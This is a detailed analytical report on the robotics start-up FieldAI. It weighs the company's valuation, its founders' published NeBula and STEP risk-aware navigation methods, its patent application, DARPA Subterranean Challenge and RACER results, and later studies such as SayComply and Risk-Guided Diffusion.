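*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, measured how far the special rights of the newest shares inflate headline valuations. For 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion, they used the companies' legal filings to calculate what each class of share was worth given its rights. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the fair value they calculated, and 14 were more than double it. The companies with the largest gaps had given new investors strong promises, such as a guaranteed return when the company listed on the stock market.

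If FieldAI were an average member of that group, the $10 billion would correspond to a fair value of about $6.8 billion. The true correction could be much smaller, because FieldAI's share terms are unknown and a plain right to get the investment back first matters less than a guaranteed return. The calculation also assumes that the new investors paid a sensible price for their own shares. It corrects for share terms but not for excess optimism, so a company could be more overvalued than the result suggests.

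Employees and early investors sometimes sell shares before a company lists, and the prices they get would be a useful check on the reported valuation. For FieldAI there is only an estimate. The jobs site TrueUp, using the data service Notice.co, shows a value of $1.6 billion as of 5 May 2026, 20% below the 2025 round. A discount of that size would be ordinary, because such shares usually lack the protections new investors get. The page records no sale, so the estimate may be little more than the 2025 valuation with a standard deduction. It is not good evidence that buyers in May valued FieldAI at a sixth of what investors reportedly agreed to in October.

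## Published methods: how a robot plans a route by risk

FieldAI has published little about how its software works, but its founders published much more about the systems they built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Agha, Fan and their colleagues described two of them in detail: NeBula, which controlled teams of robots, and STEP, a method for deciding where one robot can safely walk or drive. Both ran in caves, mines and a DARPA competition. They are the best available guide to what FieldAI sells, although the product may have diverged from them over more than three years.

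### Finding a way without a map

A robot in a mine or on a half-built site can't rely on satellites and a stored map the way a car's navigation system does. It has to work out its position from its own sensors, mostly by matching each new view of its surroundings to earlier ones. The main sensor is usually lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections. One sweep produces a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points marking where the laser hit something.

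Even a one-degree error in the robot's estimate of its heading makes a wall 20 metres away appear about 35 centimetres from its true position. The robot also needs a map to find its position and needs its position to build the map, so it estimates both at once, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

No estimate of this kind is exact, so the software keeps a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. Suppose a robot's lidar gets no reflection from a patch of floor ahead. The patch could be a hole, or solid floor that the laser missed. The software starts with a 10% probability of a hole. A scan comes back empty 90% of the time over a hole and 20% of the time over solid floor. After one empty scan, the probability of a hole is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or about 33%. A second empty scan from another angle raises it to 69%, if the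 two scans err independently. Software that kept only the more likely answer would report "floor" after the first scan and "hole" after the second. Because the belief also includes the 33% chance of a hole after the first scan, the planner can send the robot for another look before it drives on.

Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2021) built a complete system on this idea in *NeBula* (Networked Belief-aware Perceptual Autonomy). Its beliefs cover the robot's position, the map, the health of the robot's hardware, the state of its teammates and the quality of the radio link. The team blamed much of the fragility of robots on engineers who design each component as if the others worked perfectly. A conventional planner treats the map it receives as finished, whereas NeBula's planner accounts for the map's uncertainty and can choose a movement because it will improve the map.

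The rest of the architecture works on this shared store of beliefs. Perception programs turn sensor readings into beliefs about position, terrain and objects. Planning happens at three levels. A mission planner gives each robot its goals, a second planner works out how to search a large area, and a local planner decides which ground the robot can cross and how fast. Communication programs synchronise the robots' beliefs whenever the radio works, and each robot continues alone if the connection drops. Other programs show the results to a single human supervisor. The team kept the code for each machine's motors and sensors separate from the planners, which let them run NeBula on wheeled rovers, robot dogs, drones and full-size passenger vehicles.

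NeBula also estimates the robot's movement in several ways in parallel, using lidar, cameras, radar, thermal images, wheel rotation and foot contact with the ground. It checks each estimate for signs of failure. If the position estimate fails but the speed estimate is still reliable, the robot can steer using speed alone, and if both fail it can stop. The 2021 version switched between estimates. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that blends them according to their quality. This version also keeps only the map around the robot in memory and holds the number of lidar points per scan steady, so that a small onboard computer can keep up on a large site.

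### From laser dots to a map of hazards

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning. Dixit, Fan and colleagues published a longer version under the same title in 2023, with checks for mud and water, a better test for hidden drops and ways for the robot to free itself when stuck.

Both teams treat *traversability*, how safely a given robot can cross a given piece of ground, as a cost that is high where the robot would get stuck or damaged. The cost depends on the map, the robot's position and motion, and the command it is about to carry out. Each type of robot needs its own way of calculating it. Because the map is uncertain, the cost of crossing any square of ground is uncertain too.

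STEP starts by merging scans from the robot's sensors, which may include several lidars and depth cameras. It filters out noise and reflections from the robot's own body, lines up the remaining points and corrects for movement between measurements. It then adds recent scans to fill the gaps, and labels each point with its age because older points have larger position errors.

Next, STEP separates ground from obstacles by fitting lines to the points. This is hard in caves, where it can mistake walls and low ceilings for ground when a rock hides the real floor. STEP then divides the ground into a grid and estimates the height of each square with a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining repeated measurements that gives more weight to the reliable ones, in this case the recent ones. The filter also estimates the uncertainty of each height, which is large where few laser pulses landed.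 The result, which engineers call a 2.5D map, stores only one height per square, so it can't show both a walkway and the floor beneath it.

STEP then scores each square for several hazards:

| Hazard | How STEP scores it |
|---|---|
| Collision | Distance to the nearest obstacle |
| Step | Height difference between neighbouring squares |
| Tip-over | Slope of the ground and the direction the robot faces |
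| Slip | Shape of the ground and its material; mud and water reflect the laser weakly |
| Hidden drop | A patch with no laser reflections although nothing blocks the view |

Some squares are out of bounds whatever their other scores, such as those with an obstacle at the height of the robot's body or a step that is too high. The Husky, a wheeled robot used in the tests, has 10 centimetres of clearance under its belly. To detect a 10-centimetre step from 100 metres away, the robot would have to measure its angle to within 0.06 degrees, which Dixit and colleagues thought might be impossible. STEP therefore adjusts its threshold at long range to avoid false alarms.

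A robot turning out of a narrow passage into a new room would also detect holes that weren't there, because the lidar gets no reflection from either a hole or floor it hasn't swept yet. The 2023 version marks an empty patch as a drop only after the robot has had a clear view of it from positions far enough apart. Until then a real drop is unmarked, though the planner may still avoid it because the ground there is so uncertain.

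### Why the average is a poor guide

Each square now has an uncertain cost, and the planner needs a single number to compare routes. The average is the simplest choice, but Fan and colleagues rejected it because it gives too little weight to rare disasters. In an invented example, path A always has a cost of 4, while path B has a cost of 2 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1, perhaps because it crosses a plank that may not hold. B's average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3, so a planner that minimises the average always chooses B.

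STEP uses *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), a measure familiar from finance. It is the average cost over the worst share of possible outcomes:

CVaR(R, α) = min over z of E[ z + max(R − z, 0) ÷ (1 − α) ]

R is the uncertain cost. α is the *risk level*, a setting between 0 and 1, and 1 − α is the share of worst outcomes that counts, so α = 0.8 counts the worst 20%. E is the probability-weighted average over all outcomes. z is a trial threshold, and max(R − z, 0) is how far the cost exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't. "Min over z" means trying every threshold and keeping the lowest result. At α = 0.8, the threshold that gives this result is the cost at the edge of the worst 20%.

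At α = 0.8, a threshold of 5 for path B gives 5 + 0.1 × 7 ÷ 0.2 = 8.5. A threshold of 2 gives 2 + 0.1 × 10 ÷ 0.2 = 7, the lowest value of any threshold. Averaging B's worst 20% of outcomes directly also gives 7, because half of them have a cost of 12 and half a cost of 2. Path A's cost is still 4, so the planner avoids the plank. For any risk level up to 0.9, B's CVaR is (3 − 2α) ÷ (1 − α). This equals path A's cost of 4 at α = 0.5, so the planner chooses path B below that level and path A above it.

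To save computing time, STEP assumes that each hazard score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the scores vary independently. It takes their weighted average, and the formula becomes:

CVaR = μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) ÷ (1 − α)

μ is the average cost and σ its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point with a share α of the curve to its left. The number that multiplies σ depends only on the risk level: about 0.8 at α = 0.5, 1.4 at 0.8 and 2.1 at 0.95. Every square thus costs its average plus a surcharge for uncertainty. When the robot gets closer and sees a square better, σ falls and so does the price of crossing it.

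Path B has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, so the shortcut is easy to compare with the exact answer.

| Risk level α | Path A | Path B, exact | Path B, bell-curve shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 12 | 9.2 |

The shortcut is nearly right at 0.8. At 0.95, where an operator wants the most protection, it gives a cost of 9.2 instead of the true 12. At low settings it is too cautious, and a robot using it would switch from path B to path A at about 0.19. Path B is an extreme case because it has only two possible costs, but the possible costs of a route with an undetected shaft are more like path B's than like a bell curve.

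The assumption that the scores are independent is also doubtful. The collision and step scores both rely on the height map, so one bad height estimate can make both wrong. If two equally weighted scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors always match, their average also has a standard deviation of 1, but STEP would calculate 0.71. Engineers can compensate by choosing a higher risk level, but then the setting no longer corresponds to a literal share of outcomes.

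### From the risk map to the motors

STEP plans long routes with A*, a standard search method that chooses which square of the grid to explore next by adding the route's score so far to an estimate of the distance left. The score combines each square's CVaR with a small penalty for distance, so safety matters more than a short trip. Adding up the squares' CVaRs is more cautious than calculating one CVaR for the whole trip, because things rarely go badly on every square. It also ensures that the best route at the start stays best unless the robot learns something new.

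This route is a line on the grid that doesn't account for the robot's momentum or turning circle. STEP therefore uses *model predictive control*, which simulates the robot's motion over a short stretch ahead, chooses a series of commands, starts to carry them out and then plans again from the new position. It begins with a library of candidate movements, including the previous plan, a braking manoeuvre, U-turns and random variations. It picks the best-scoring candidate and improves it by solving a simplified version of the problem several times. The solution must stay within limits on acceleration, speed, tilt and the distance between the robot's outline and each forbidden area. If STEP finds no solution, the robot takes the best-scoring collision-free movement in the library, or brakes as hard as it can if every candidate would hit something.

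On Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, the software also chooses how the robot walks. A trained model estimates the probability that the robot is slipping. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the robot switches to a crawl that keeps three feet on the ground. Under a low ceiling, it lowers its body by 16 centimetres. All the traversability software used about one core of an ordinary Intel processor, so it was practical to run onboard years before FieldAI sold it.

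Both papers describe a speed limit meant to protect the robot in riskier places, but their formula sets it to a constant multiplied by the risk. As printed, the formula would let the robot go faster on worse ground and bring it almost to a halt on safe ground. This is probably a mistake in the papers and not in the robots' code, but anyone rebuilding STEP from them would have to correct it.

The risk level, α, sets how cautious the robot is. Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations on random maps, with a goal eight metres away. At α = 0.05 the planner usually took short paths, and at 0.95 it made long detours. The simulations assumed that the robot always knew its exact position, so they tested the effect of α but not the whole system. On the map of an abandoned subway, a high α had the drawback of closing narrow openings and enlarging the obstacles. If the robot can't find any route, STEP gradually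 lowers α until one appears. In a dangerous spot, it can also tolerate more risk to escape. These choices are sensible for a robot alone in a cave, but they mean that STEP can relax its risk limit, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold.

Dixit and colleagues acknowledged that STEP did not predict moving obstacles and judged the ground in the same way at every speed. They also acknowledged that its laser-based check could only roughly tell mud from normal ground. The first limitation matters most for FieldAI, because its robots encounter forklifts, which a robot in a cave does not. The company must have found a way to handle moving people and vehicles, but its technical pages don't explain it.

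### What FieldAI says it has added

According to FieldAI's product page *Field Foundation Models*, the current system has three layers. Dynamics Foundation Models control how a particular type of body balances, walks and handles objects. Field Foundation Models, a name the company also uses for the whole system, supply memory, reasoning and risk awareness. Multiagent Foundation Models divide a mission among different robots based on what each can do. A "Belief World Model" estimates uncertainty, and when uncertainty is high, the robot slows down, takes another route or gathers more information.

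Much of this has an ancestor in the founders' papers.

| Part of the system | What the founders published | What rests on FieldAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Belief World Model | NeBula's store of beliefs and its uncertainty-aware planners | How much of the work a large trained network does |
| Risk layer | STEP's hazard scores, CVaR and route planning | The method the product uses now |
| Dynamics model | Simple equations of motion and a trained slip detector | One family of models for balance, walking and handling objects |
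| Multi-robot model | NeBula's task allocation and shared maps | A foundation model that does the same job |
| Onboard processing | STEP on about one processor core | The complete system running on the robot in real time |

FieldAI's engineers had already built robots that planned around their own uncertainty, which makes the company's claims about navigation believable. That earlier work doesn't show that a foundation model now handles navigation, since STEP consists mostly of hand-written geometry and optimisation. Neither the product page nor an earlier technical post mentions CVaR, the central formula, so we can only infer that FieldAI still uses it.

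FieldAI's account of the dynamics layer has changed. In that earlier post, FieldAI (2024) said its models focused on high-level decisions and worked with a robot's walking software "without descending to actuator control". Cen describes the dynamics model as assessing which movements are feasible. On its current page, FieldAI makes a much larger claim, that the layer itself handles balance, walking and manipulation. FieldAI may well have built this since 2024, but the founders' navigation papers offer little support for the claim, and the page gives no test results.

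The page also includes the claim, without figures, that FieldAI's design needs "orders of magnitude" less data and computing power than mainstream methods. This is plausible for navigation, because a programmer can specify the slope at which a robot tips over, whereas a network has to learn it from many examples. Grasping a bag of cement is harder to reduce to a few equations. FieldAI still does plenty of training. According to the 2024 post, it also uses its simulations to train robots to walk by trial and error, and it tests each version of its software for hundreds of hours before release.

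Cen reports that the onboard software responds in under 100 milliseconds, and that Agha thinks industrial robots need a reliability closer to 99.999%. How often a robot could fail at that level depends on whether reliability is measured per decision or per mission. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, one error in 100,000 comes to nearly three errors in an eight-hour shift. If reliability is measured per mission, a robot that runs ten missions a day would fail about once in 27 years. No test FieldAI has published so far shows which of these failure rates its robots come close to.

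FieldAI's research page, *FFM*, cites hundreds of publications by members of its team. The company is probably too young to have produced them all, and many presumably date from earlier jobs. More recent work includes *TravSUITE*, in which Triest, Shaban and colleagues presented a method for fast off-road driving at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. Its authors include a David Fan, presumably FieldAI's chief technology officer. The method uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers how heavily to penalize different terrain from examples of good driving. *TravSUITE* still calls off-road traversability "a fundamental challenge".

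### The patent application

More details of one newer technique are public because FieldAI has applied for a US patent on it. FieldAI filed the application in February 2025 and a provisional one a year earlier, according to Prosecution Insights' tracking page, *System and Method for Uncertainty-Aware Traversability Estimation with Optimum-Fidelity Scan Data*. The technique addresses a common problem with cheap robots, whose sensors collect sparse and incomplete data about the ground.

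Training starts with a high-quality scan of a real place, which the software turns into an accurate map of heights and free space. The software then picks a virtual viewpoint and generates a synthetic point cloud that imitates what a scanner would record from there. Cen says that FieldAI adds noise to resemble a low-resolution sensor. A machine-learning model learns to predict the terrain's features, such as slope and step height, from this noisy point cloud. The correct answers come from the original scan, so nobody has to label the ground by hand.

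The model predicts a range of values for each feature, and the software calculates the probability that the true value is below a critical threshold. Suppose a robot can climb 20 centimetres, and the model predicts a step of 14 centimetres with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the robot can climb the step is about 93%. CVaR would also account for how severe a failure is. The patent's calculation counts a 21-centimetre kerb and a two-metre drop equally as failures, although the drop is far more dangerous. FieldAI could apply CVaR to the uncertainty in the model's predictions, although it hasn't said that it does.

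The patent office has not accepted the application so far. FieldAI's arguments persuaded the examiner to withdraw a final rejection from October 2025, but the examiner then rejected the main claims again as an obvious combination of three earlier filings about vehicles. As of 29 May 2026, the second rejection was not final and FieldAI could still respond. The company may win the argument, because some of the examiner's comparisons look loose. For example, for the step that calculates a probability, the examiner cited a rule that treats a moving object as important when it comes within a certain distance.

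The site estimates a 46% chance that the patent will be granted, based on only 22 decisions by the same examiner. Even a granted patent would cover only one part of the system, and examiners judge whether an idea is new, not whether it works better than the alternatives. The application is more useful as evidence that FieldAI has combined the founders' explicit maps with trained models, as the company says.

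### The alternative: learning from pictures and words

A vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction into lists of numbers and passes them through a large network, which outputs the robot's next short series of movements. It needs no separate hazard scores or route planner. Developers adapt an existing model of images and text by training it on recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering. Each recording pairs images and an instruction with the movements that followed, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles the recorded movements.

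The best argument for this approach is that nobody can list every hazard in advance. Fresh concrete, for example, has no step, slope or obstacle. STEP might detect that its wet surface reflects the laser weakly, but it has no way to represent a floor that the robot would ruin. A model trained on millions of pictures may recognise the wooden formwork around the concrete. Such a model can also follow an instruction like "check whether the fire door is shut" and can learn to open the door, while STEP does neither. Even Cen, who is critical of these models, says that Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, was the first able to combine skills it already had to attempt unfamiliar tasks. General-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra rely even more on knowledge from outside robotics.

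FieldAI's design is strongest where mistakes are rare but serious. Developers don't send robots down mine shafts to collect training data, so recordings contain few serious accidents. A planner with a height map can calculate that a fall would be fatal without needing recorded examples of falls. Its decisions are also easier to check. If a robot using STEP doesn't enter a corridor, an engineer can look up which hazard score was too high. A vision-language-action model may assign probabilities to its movements, but these mostly reflect how typical a movement was in the recordings, and a typical movement can still be dangerous. Cen's objection that such models depend on flat images is less convincing, because developers can add depth sensors.

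The two designs can also work together. A vision-language model could spot the wet concrete and choose the robot's destination, while a planner like STEP checks every movement for risk. FieldAI's 2024 post lists vision-language and language models among its trained components, so its own system mixes the two designs more than Agha's remarks about rivals suggest. STEP is published almost in full and runs on a modest processor, so a competitor with a strong vision-language-action model could add a similar risk check without FieldAI's help. It would still need the years of tuning on real sites that the papers leave out.

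## Field trials and published tests

The founders' papers explain how their software picks a route. A customer also needs to know how often a robot using it falls, gets stuck or misses what it was sent to find. The best early evidence comes from two programmes that DARPA ran at sites it chose. Two later papers combine the same ideas with trained models, one of them written mostly by FieldAI employees.

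### How the Subterranean Challenge worked

From 2018 to 2021, DARPA ran a contest for robots that could search mines, damaged buildings and caves before soldiers or rescuers went in. In *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), the winning team put the cost of the whole contest at $82 million.

DARPA hid objects such as backpacks, phones, drills and mannequins around an underground course. Each team had an hour to find them and scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. In the first two rounds, each course held 20 objects and a team could submit only 25 reports, which limited how often it could guess.

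The teams had no map, and nobody could enter the course before or during a run. One supervisor sat outside and could direct the robots while they were in radio range, usually only near the entrance. Farther in, a robot had to drop small radio relays behind it or travel back to report. Teams got no points for objects their robots found but didn't report before the hour ended.

Every team in the DARPA competition faced the same course, and DARPA had surveyed the true position of every object, whereas robotics developers usually choose their own test sites and publish their best videos. But the score measured much more than navigation, so a robot could cross a rockfall perfectly and still earn no points because its camera was pointed away from a backpack it needed to find.

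### CoSTAR's scores from 2019 to 2021

Agha and Fan competed on CoSTAR, a team that JPL formed with several universities. The team used NeBula on all its robots. CoSTAR's official results were uneven.

| Round | Course | Points | Objects hidden | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, August 2019 | Research mines, Pittsburgh | 11 | 40 | 2nd of 11 |
| Urban, February 2020 | Unfinished power plant, Washington State | 16 | 40 | 1st of 10 |
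| Final, first preliminary run, September 2021 | Louisville Mega Cavern, Kentucky | 1 | 20 | 7th of 8 |
| Final, second preliminary run | Same cavern | 11 | 20 | 1st of 8 |
| Final, prize run | Same cavern | 13 | 40 | 5th of 8 |

In both the tunnel and urban rounds, a team's score was the sum of its better run on each of two courses. Agha and colleagues reported that in the tunnel round one wheeled Husky drove 1.26 kilometres, much of it out of radio contact, and built a map with an error below 1% of the distance. A drone flew only 35 metres in 43 seconds before poor light ruined its position estimate. Long, featureless walls also made it hard for the ground robots to estimate their position, which they did at that point with lidar alone. The team responded by adding the other kinds of sensor that NeBula later used in parallel.

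CoSTAR brought two Spot robot dogs to the urban round and assigned one to the stairs. On their best course, the team's four robots covered about 2.3 kilometres and found nine of the 20 objects. They missed some objects because no robot reached them and others because they were outside the cameras' view. One was in a spot that only a drone could have seen. CoSTAR beat nine other teams with 40% of the available points, but left much of the building unsearched.

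The pandemic stopped the physical cave round, so CoSTAR ran its own test in Valentine Cave, a lava tube in California. Spot made four runs averaging 400 metres, and the operator only started each one. The runs ended when the robot had covered every part of the cave it could reach. It also found all five objects counted in the team's results. This is weaker evidence than a DARPA score because CoSTAR chose the cave and hid the objects itself.

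The final combined all three kinds of terrain. DARPA (2021) lists the prize run scores as 23 for CERBERUS, 23 for the Australian team CSIRO Data61, 18 for MARBLE, 17 for Explorer and 13 for CoSTAR. CERBERUS won the tiebreak because it scored its last point earlier in its hour, according to DARPA's event blog (2021). Field AI's *Our Journey* goes from the 2020 urban win to off-road vehicles without mentioning the final. Someone who read only that page could easily think the founders had won the whole contest.

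### What went wrong in the final

CoSTAR's 2025 addendum to the NeBula paper, again by Agha and colleagues, describes hardware failures that hurt two of the team's runs. In the first preliminary run, a camera failure disabled the system that records objects, so the robots travelled 2.29 kilometres but scored only one point. The next day, five robots covered 1.63 kilometres in half an hour and earned the best score of any team. In the prize run a day later, devices inside the robots' walking and driving systems failed, the team couldn't deploy its robots as planned, and seven robots covered only 1.05 kilometres in an hour. The addendum attributes the failures to pandemic restrictions that kept engineers away from their laboratory and robots.

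This is the team's own explanation, and its rivals prepared during the same pandemic, though perhaps with better access to their machines. The second preliminary run supports it, because a team with poor navigation software would have been unlikely to come first on that course. But the explanation is less helpful to FieldAI as a business than it was to CoSTAR as a research team. FieldAI sells software for other manufacturers' robots, so it is also affected when those robots break down. If a robot can't leave its dock, the site manager gets no nightly survey, whichever company made the faulty part.

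Even in the good run, three robots failed. A Spot fell after 278 metres, a Husky got stuck after 180 metres and a drone got stuck after 60. Two other Spots walked 533 and 584 metres and were still going when time ran out. Together the robots travelled 1,635 metres, or 545 metres per failure. DARPA had designed the course to defeat robots, so the failure rate on an ordinary building site should be much lower. This figure is still the closest thing to a failure rate in the founders' competition papers.

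The team's design also saved some of the fallen Spot's data. The robot had gone out of radio range 80 seconds before it fell, with 22 messages about objects still unsent. Another Spot walked close enough to collect ten of them and pass them to the supervisor.

### STEP outside the laboratory

STEP, the founders' method for planning routes by risk, was the part of NeBula that kept these robots on safe ground. Dixit and colleagues wrote that the robot planned safe paths through six difficult stretches of the final course, including a mock-up of a warehouse after an earthquake, a staircase hidden at the end of a narrow corridor, and a cave opening so low that a person would have to crawl.

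The STEP paper's evidence from the field tests is a set of pictures, with the robot's camera view beside the risk map and the chosen route. They show that STEP produced sensible plans in difficult places, but the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate. CoSTAR's log from the same event includes a fall and a stuck Husky. Either could have had a cause other than STEP, such as a slipping foot or a bad position estimate, and STEP's mistakes can't be separated from other failures without a count of attempts.

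Earlier trials took place in gentler conditions. A Husky robot explored two levels of an abandoned Los Angeles subway, roughly 200 by 100 metres. In an underground storage site in Kentucky, engineers tested a recovery manoeuvre by forcing a robot into a dangerous tilt on a pile of rubble, and it successfully backed down the way it had come. They did not test whether the robot would have avoided the rubble.

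The field trials provide the least evidence about the risk level, α, which sets how cautious the robot is. In the subway, the team mapped the risk in one place at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. STEP marked a low pile of metal there to be avoided, although the Husky could probably have driven over it. But the team did not report driving the same real course repeatedly at different settings, so the results don't show how many falls a higher α prevents or how much of a site it causes the robot to leave unvisited. A customer would want to know both before choosing a setting.

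By the end of the contest, CoSTAR had run more than 150 field tests at 27 sites, including working mines, lava tubes and a power plant. Much of this testing produced no published statistics. Agha and colleagues considered constant field testing a critical lesson of the project.

FieldAI's founders share this experience with many others. The 2021 NeBula paper has more than 70 authors. Besides Agha and Fan, at least two of them (Muhammad Fadhil Ginting and Sung-Kyun Kim) later listed FieldAI as their employer or affiliation.

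### RACER and the claim about eight courses

The founders' second DARPA programme, RACER, put self-driving software in passenger-sized off-road vehicles. The vehicles had to cross open country at roughly the speed of a human driver, without GPS or a prepared route. RACER began in 2021 with teams from JPL, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington, all using vehicles DARPA supplied.

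Joint Forces News' *US DARPA RACER Teams Expand To A Second Course* gives the results of the first RACER experiment. Army Technology's *DARPA’s uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test* (2023) covers the third, and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) covers the fourth.

| Experiment | Completed runs, all teams together | Length of run | Top speed |
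|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Fort Irwin, California, spring 2022 | More than 40 | About 2 miles | Just under 20 mph |
| 3: Fort Irwin, March 2023 | More than 55 | About 4 to 11 miles | 25 mph |
| 4: Texas, late 2023 | More than 30 | 3 to 10 miles | 30 mph |

The vehicles clearly improved. The Texas test was also the strictest of the three, because the teams had never visited the area or seen sensor data from it, and DARPA did not let them practice when they arrived. The vehicles drove more than 150 miles with nobody on board, and did as well at night as by day. In the third experiment, a safety operator had followed each vehicle in another car.

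These figures cover only successful runs. They don't show how many runs failed or how often a person had to step in, although DARPA set the teams targets for that. They also combine the teams' results, so no one can work out JPL's share from them.

FieldAI's history page says that in 2022 the founders' team became the first in the programme to finish all eight courses on the first try. The first experiment had only six courses, so the claim may refer to the second experiment or to both combined. DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) announced the second experiment for that September at Camp Roberts in California, on harder terrain. DARPA's published figures don't confirm the number eight or rank the teams, so for now the claim rests on FieldAI's word.

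The page's milder statement that the team was a "top performer" is better supported. DARPA's first phase had three teams, and its second had two, led by the University of Washington and JPL. DARPA did not explain why Carnegie Mellon was no longer competing, but it evidently thought JPL's work was worth continuing.

It is hard to say how much of the later success is due to FieldAI. The company was founded in January 2023, before the third experiment. DARPA listed JPL's partners in the second phase as Georgia Tech and two companies, Offroad Autonomy and Duality Robotics, and did not name FieldAI. JPL (2024) reported new speed and distance records for its own project at the fifth experiment, in Texas. By then the founders had been selling their software elsewhere for more than a year.

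DARPA's RACER programme finished with its eighth experiment. *RACER’s finish line* (DARPA, 2026) names FieldAI as a company that "spun out of DARPA-funded research" at JPL. This helps confirm where the technology came from, since DARPA has no shares to sell, although it does like to show that its programmes create companies. The programme's manager, Stuart Young, said that retraining a model for a new environment now took a day instead of weeks. That is a big improvement, but it falls short of what FieldAI's backers hope for, which is a robot that works on any new site as soon as it arrives.

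### SayComply: a robot that follows the manual

A robot on an industrial site has to follow rules as well as find a safe route. A refinery may require a certain inspection procedure, and a robot's manual may forbid it to walk near people on stairs. In *SayComply*, Ginting, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a way to give a robot such rules through a language model. Six of the seven authors, including Agha and Omidshafiei, listed FieldAI as an affiliation, so the company was testing its own method.

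Language models of that time could handle only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant pages made their answers worse. The team therefore stored 62 manuals, instructions and records in layers. When a user makes a request, the software finds the two short site instructions most similar to it, then follows their references to the most relevant full manual. The language model separately picks out any useful records of past inspections. It then writes a list of tasks for the robot, or refuses if the request would break a rule. The robot carries out the first task and reports back, and the model revises the remaining tasks.

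The team wrote 70 requests and ran them in a detailed simulation of FieldAI's office, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model.

| Method | Plans that followed the rules | Plans that followed the rules and met the request |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plans and a map of objects only | 32.9% | 30.0% |
| The three most similar documents | 72.9% | 70.0% |
| SayComply | 91.4% | 91.4% |

The middle row is the fair comparison, because a model that has never seen the rules will break many of them. SayComply handled 64 requests correctly and the standard method handled 49, a substantial gain from a better filing system. The remaining six plans all broke a rule, which is more serious than leaving a task unfinished. The team found that GPT-4 often misread tables of past measurements.

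FieldAI's staff wrote the requests, assembled the documents and ran the test in a building they knew, so an outside team's requests might well have produced a lower score. The real-world evidence is even weaker. A Spot carried out 15 kinds of request in the office, and the paper describes these as successful but gives no score. The planning ran on a laptop connected to the internet, whereas FieldAI now says its whole system runs on the robot.

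GPT-4 is also very old by late-2026 standards. Newer models read tables better, which should reduce the failures. They can also take in far longer documents, which reduces the need for SayComply's careful filing. A FieldAI customer might get better results than the paper reports, but so might a competitor who gave a current model all the manuals.

### Risk-Guided Diffusion: a learned model with a risk check

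In *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025), Thakker, Patnaik and colleagues tested the combination FieldAI now advocates, a trained model to decide where to go and a physical calculation of risk to keep it safe. They worked at JPL, Caltech and ETH Zurich, and none listed FieldAI as an affiliation. But they had ties to FieldAI's founders. Thakker had helped write the NeBula paper, and the risk maps in the new experiment came from STEP.

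The trained model, NoMaD, receives camera images and a picture of the destination. It starts with a random series of points on the ground and gradually adjusts them until they form a plausible route, a process called *diffusion*. NoMaD has no separate measure of danger, so the team checked the points against STEP's risk map after each adjustment. If the points crossed ground above a set risk, the software drew new random points, moved the existing ones back towards the last safe version, or shortened the movement.

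The team compared this with three versions of NoMaD: the one its developers released, one trained further on data that included about an hour of local driving, and one with a simple filter that cut off a route just before the first predicted collision. The tests used a wheeled robot in simulation and a Spot in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor area of sand and rocks. A safety failure meant the robot fell or stepped on a serious hazard.

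| Version | Simulation: failed / reached goal | Mars Yard, easy: failed / reached goal | Mars Yard, hard: failed / reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMaD as released | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| With further training | 50% / 47% | 30% / 70% | 49% / 26% |
| With the simple filter | 0% / 47% | No result given | No result given |
| With risk guidance | 0% / 50% | 7% / 67% | 14% / 23% |

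On real terrain, the risk check cut safety failures by a factor of 4.5 on the easy course and 3.4 on the hard one, but the robot reached the goal slightly less often. This is the best published support for the founders' basic idea because it compares the same robot with and without a risk map. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind each percentage, so the exact factors deserve little weight, but failures fell on both courses.

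The new technique added much less. In simulation, the simple filter also prevented every safety failure, and risk guidance raised the success rate only from 47% to 50%. Thakker and colleagues called the gains over the filter "modest". They explained that the robot often steered around an obstacle, lost sight of its destination and couldn't remember where it had been. A risk map doesn't solve that problem. On the hard course, the robot reached its goal in less than a quarter of the runs.

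Both results matter for FieldAI's valuation. A published risk map made a learned model several times safer, as Agha would predict. But a group outside the company did this with published methods, so a rival could too. The experiment doesn't show that learned models are hopeless without such a map. NoMaD is an older research model, and it failed every test before the extra training because it had never seen anything like the Mars Yard.

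### How far the trials apply to today's robots

CoSTAR made 11 official runs in the Subterranean Challenge, lasting about ten hours in total. A robot that patrolled a building site for just an hour a night would pass that total within two weeks. So short a trial is unlikely to reveal rare failures. To be 95% confident that a robot meets Agha's 99.999% standard, counted per mission, a tester would need about 300,000 missions in a row without a failure.

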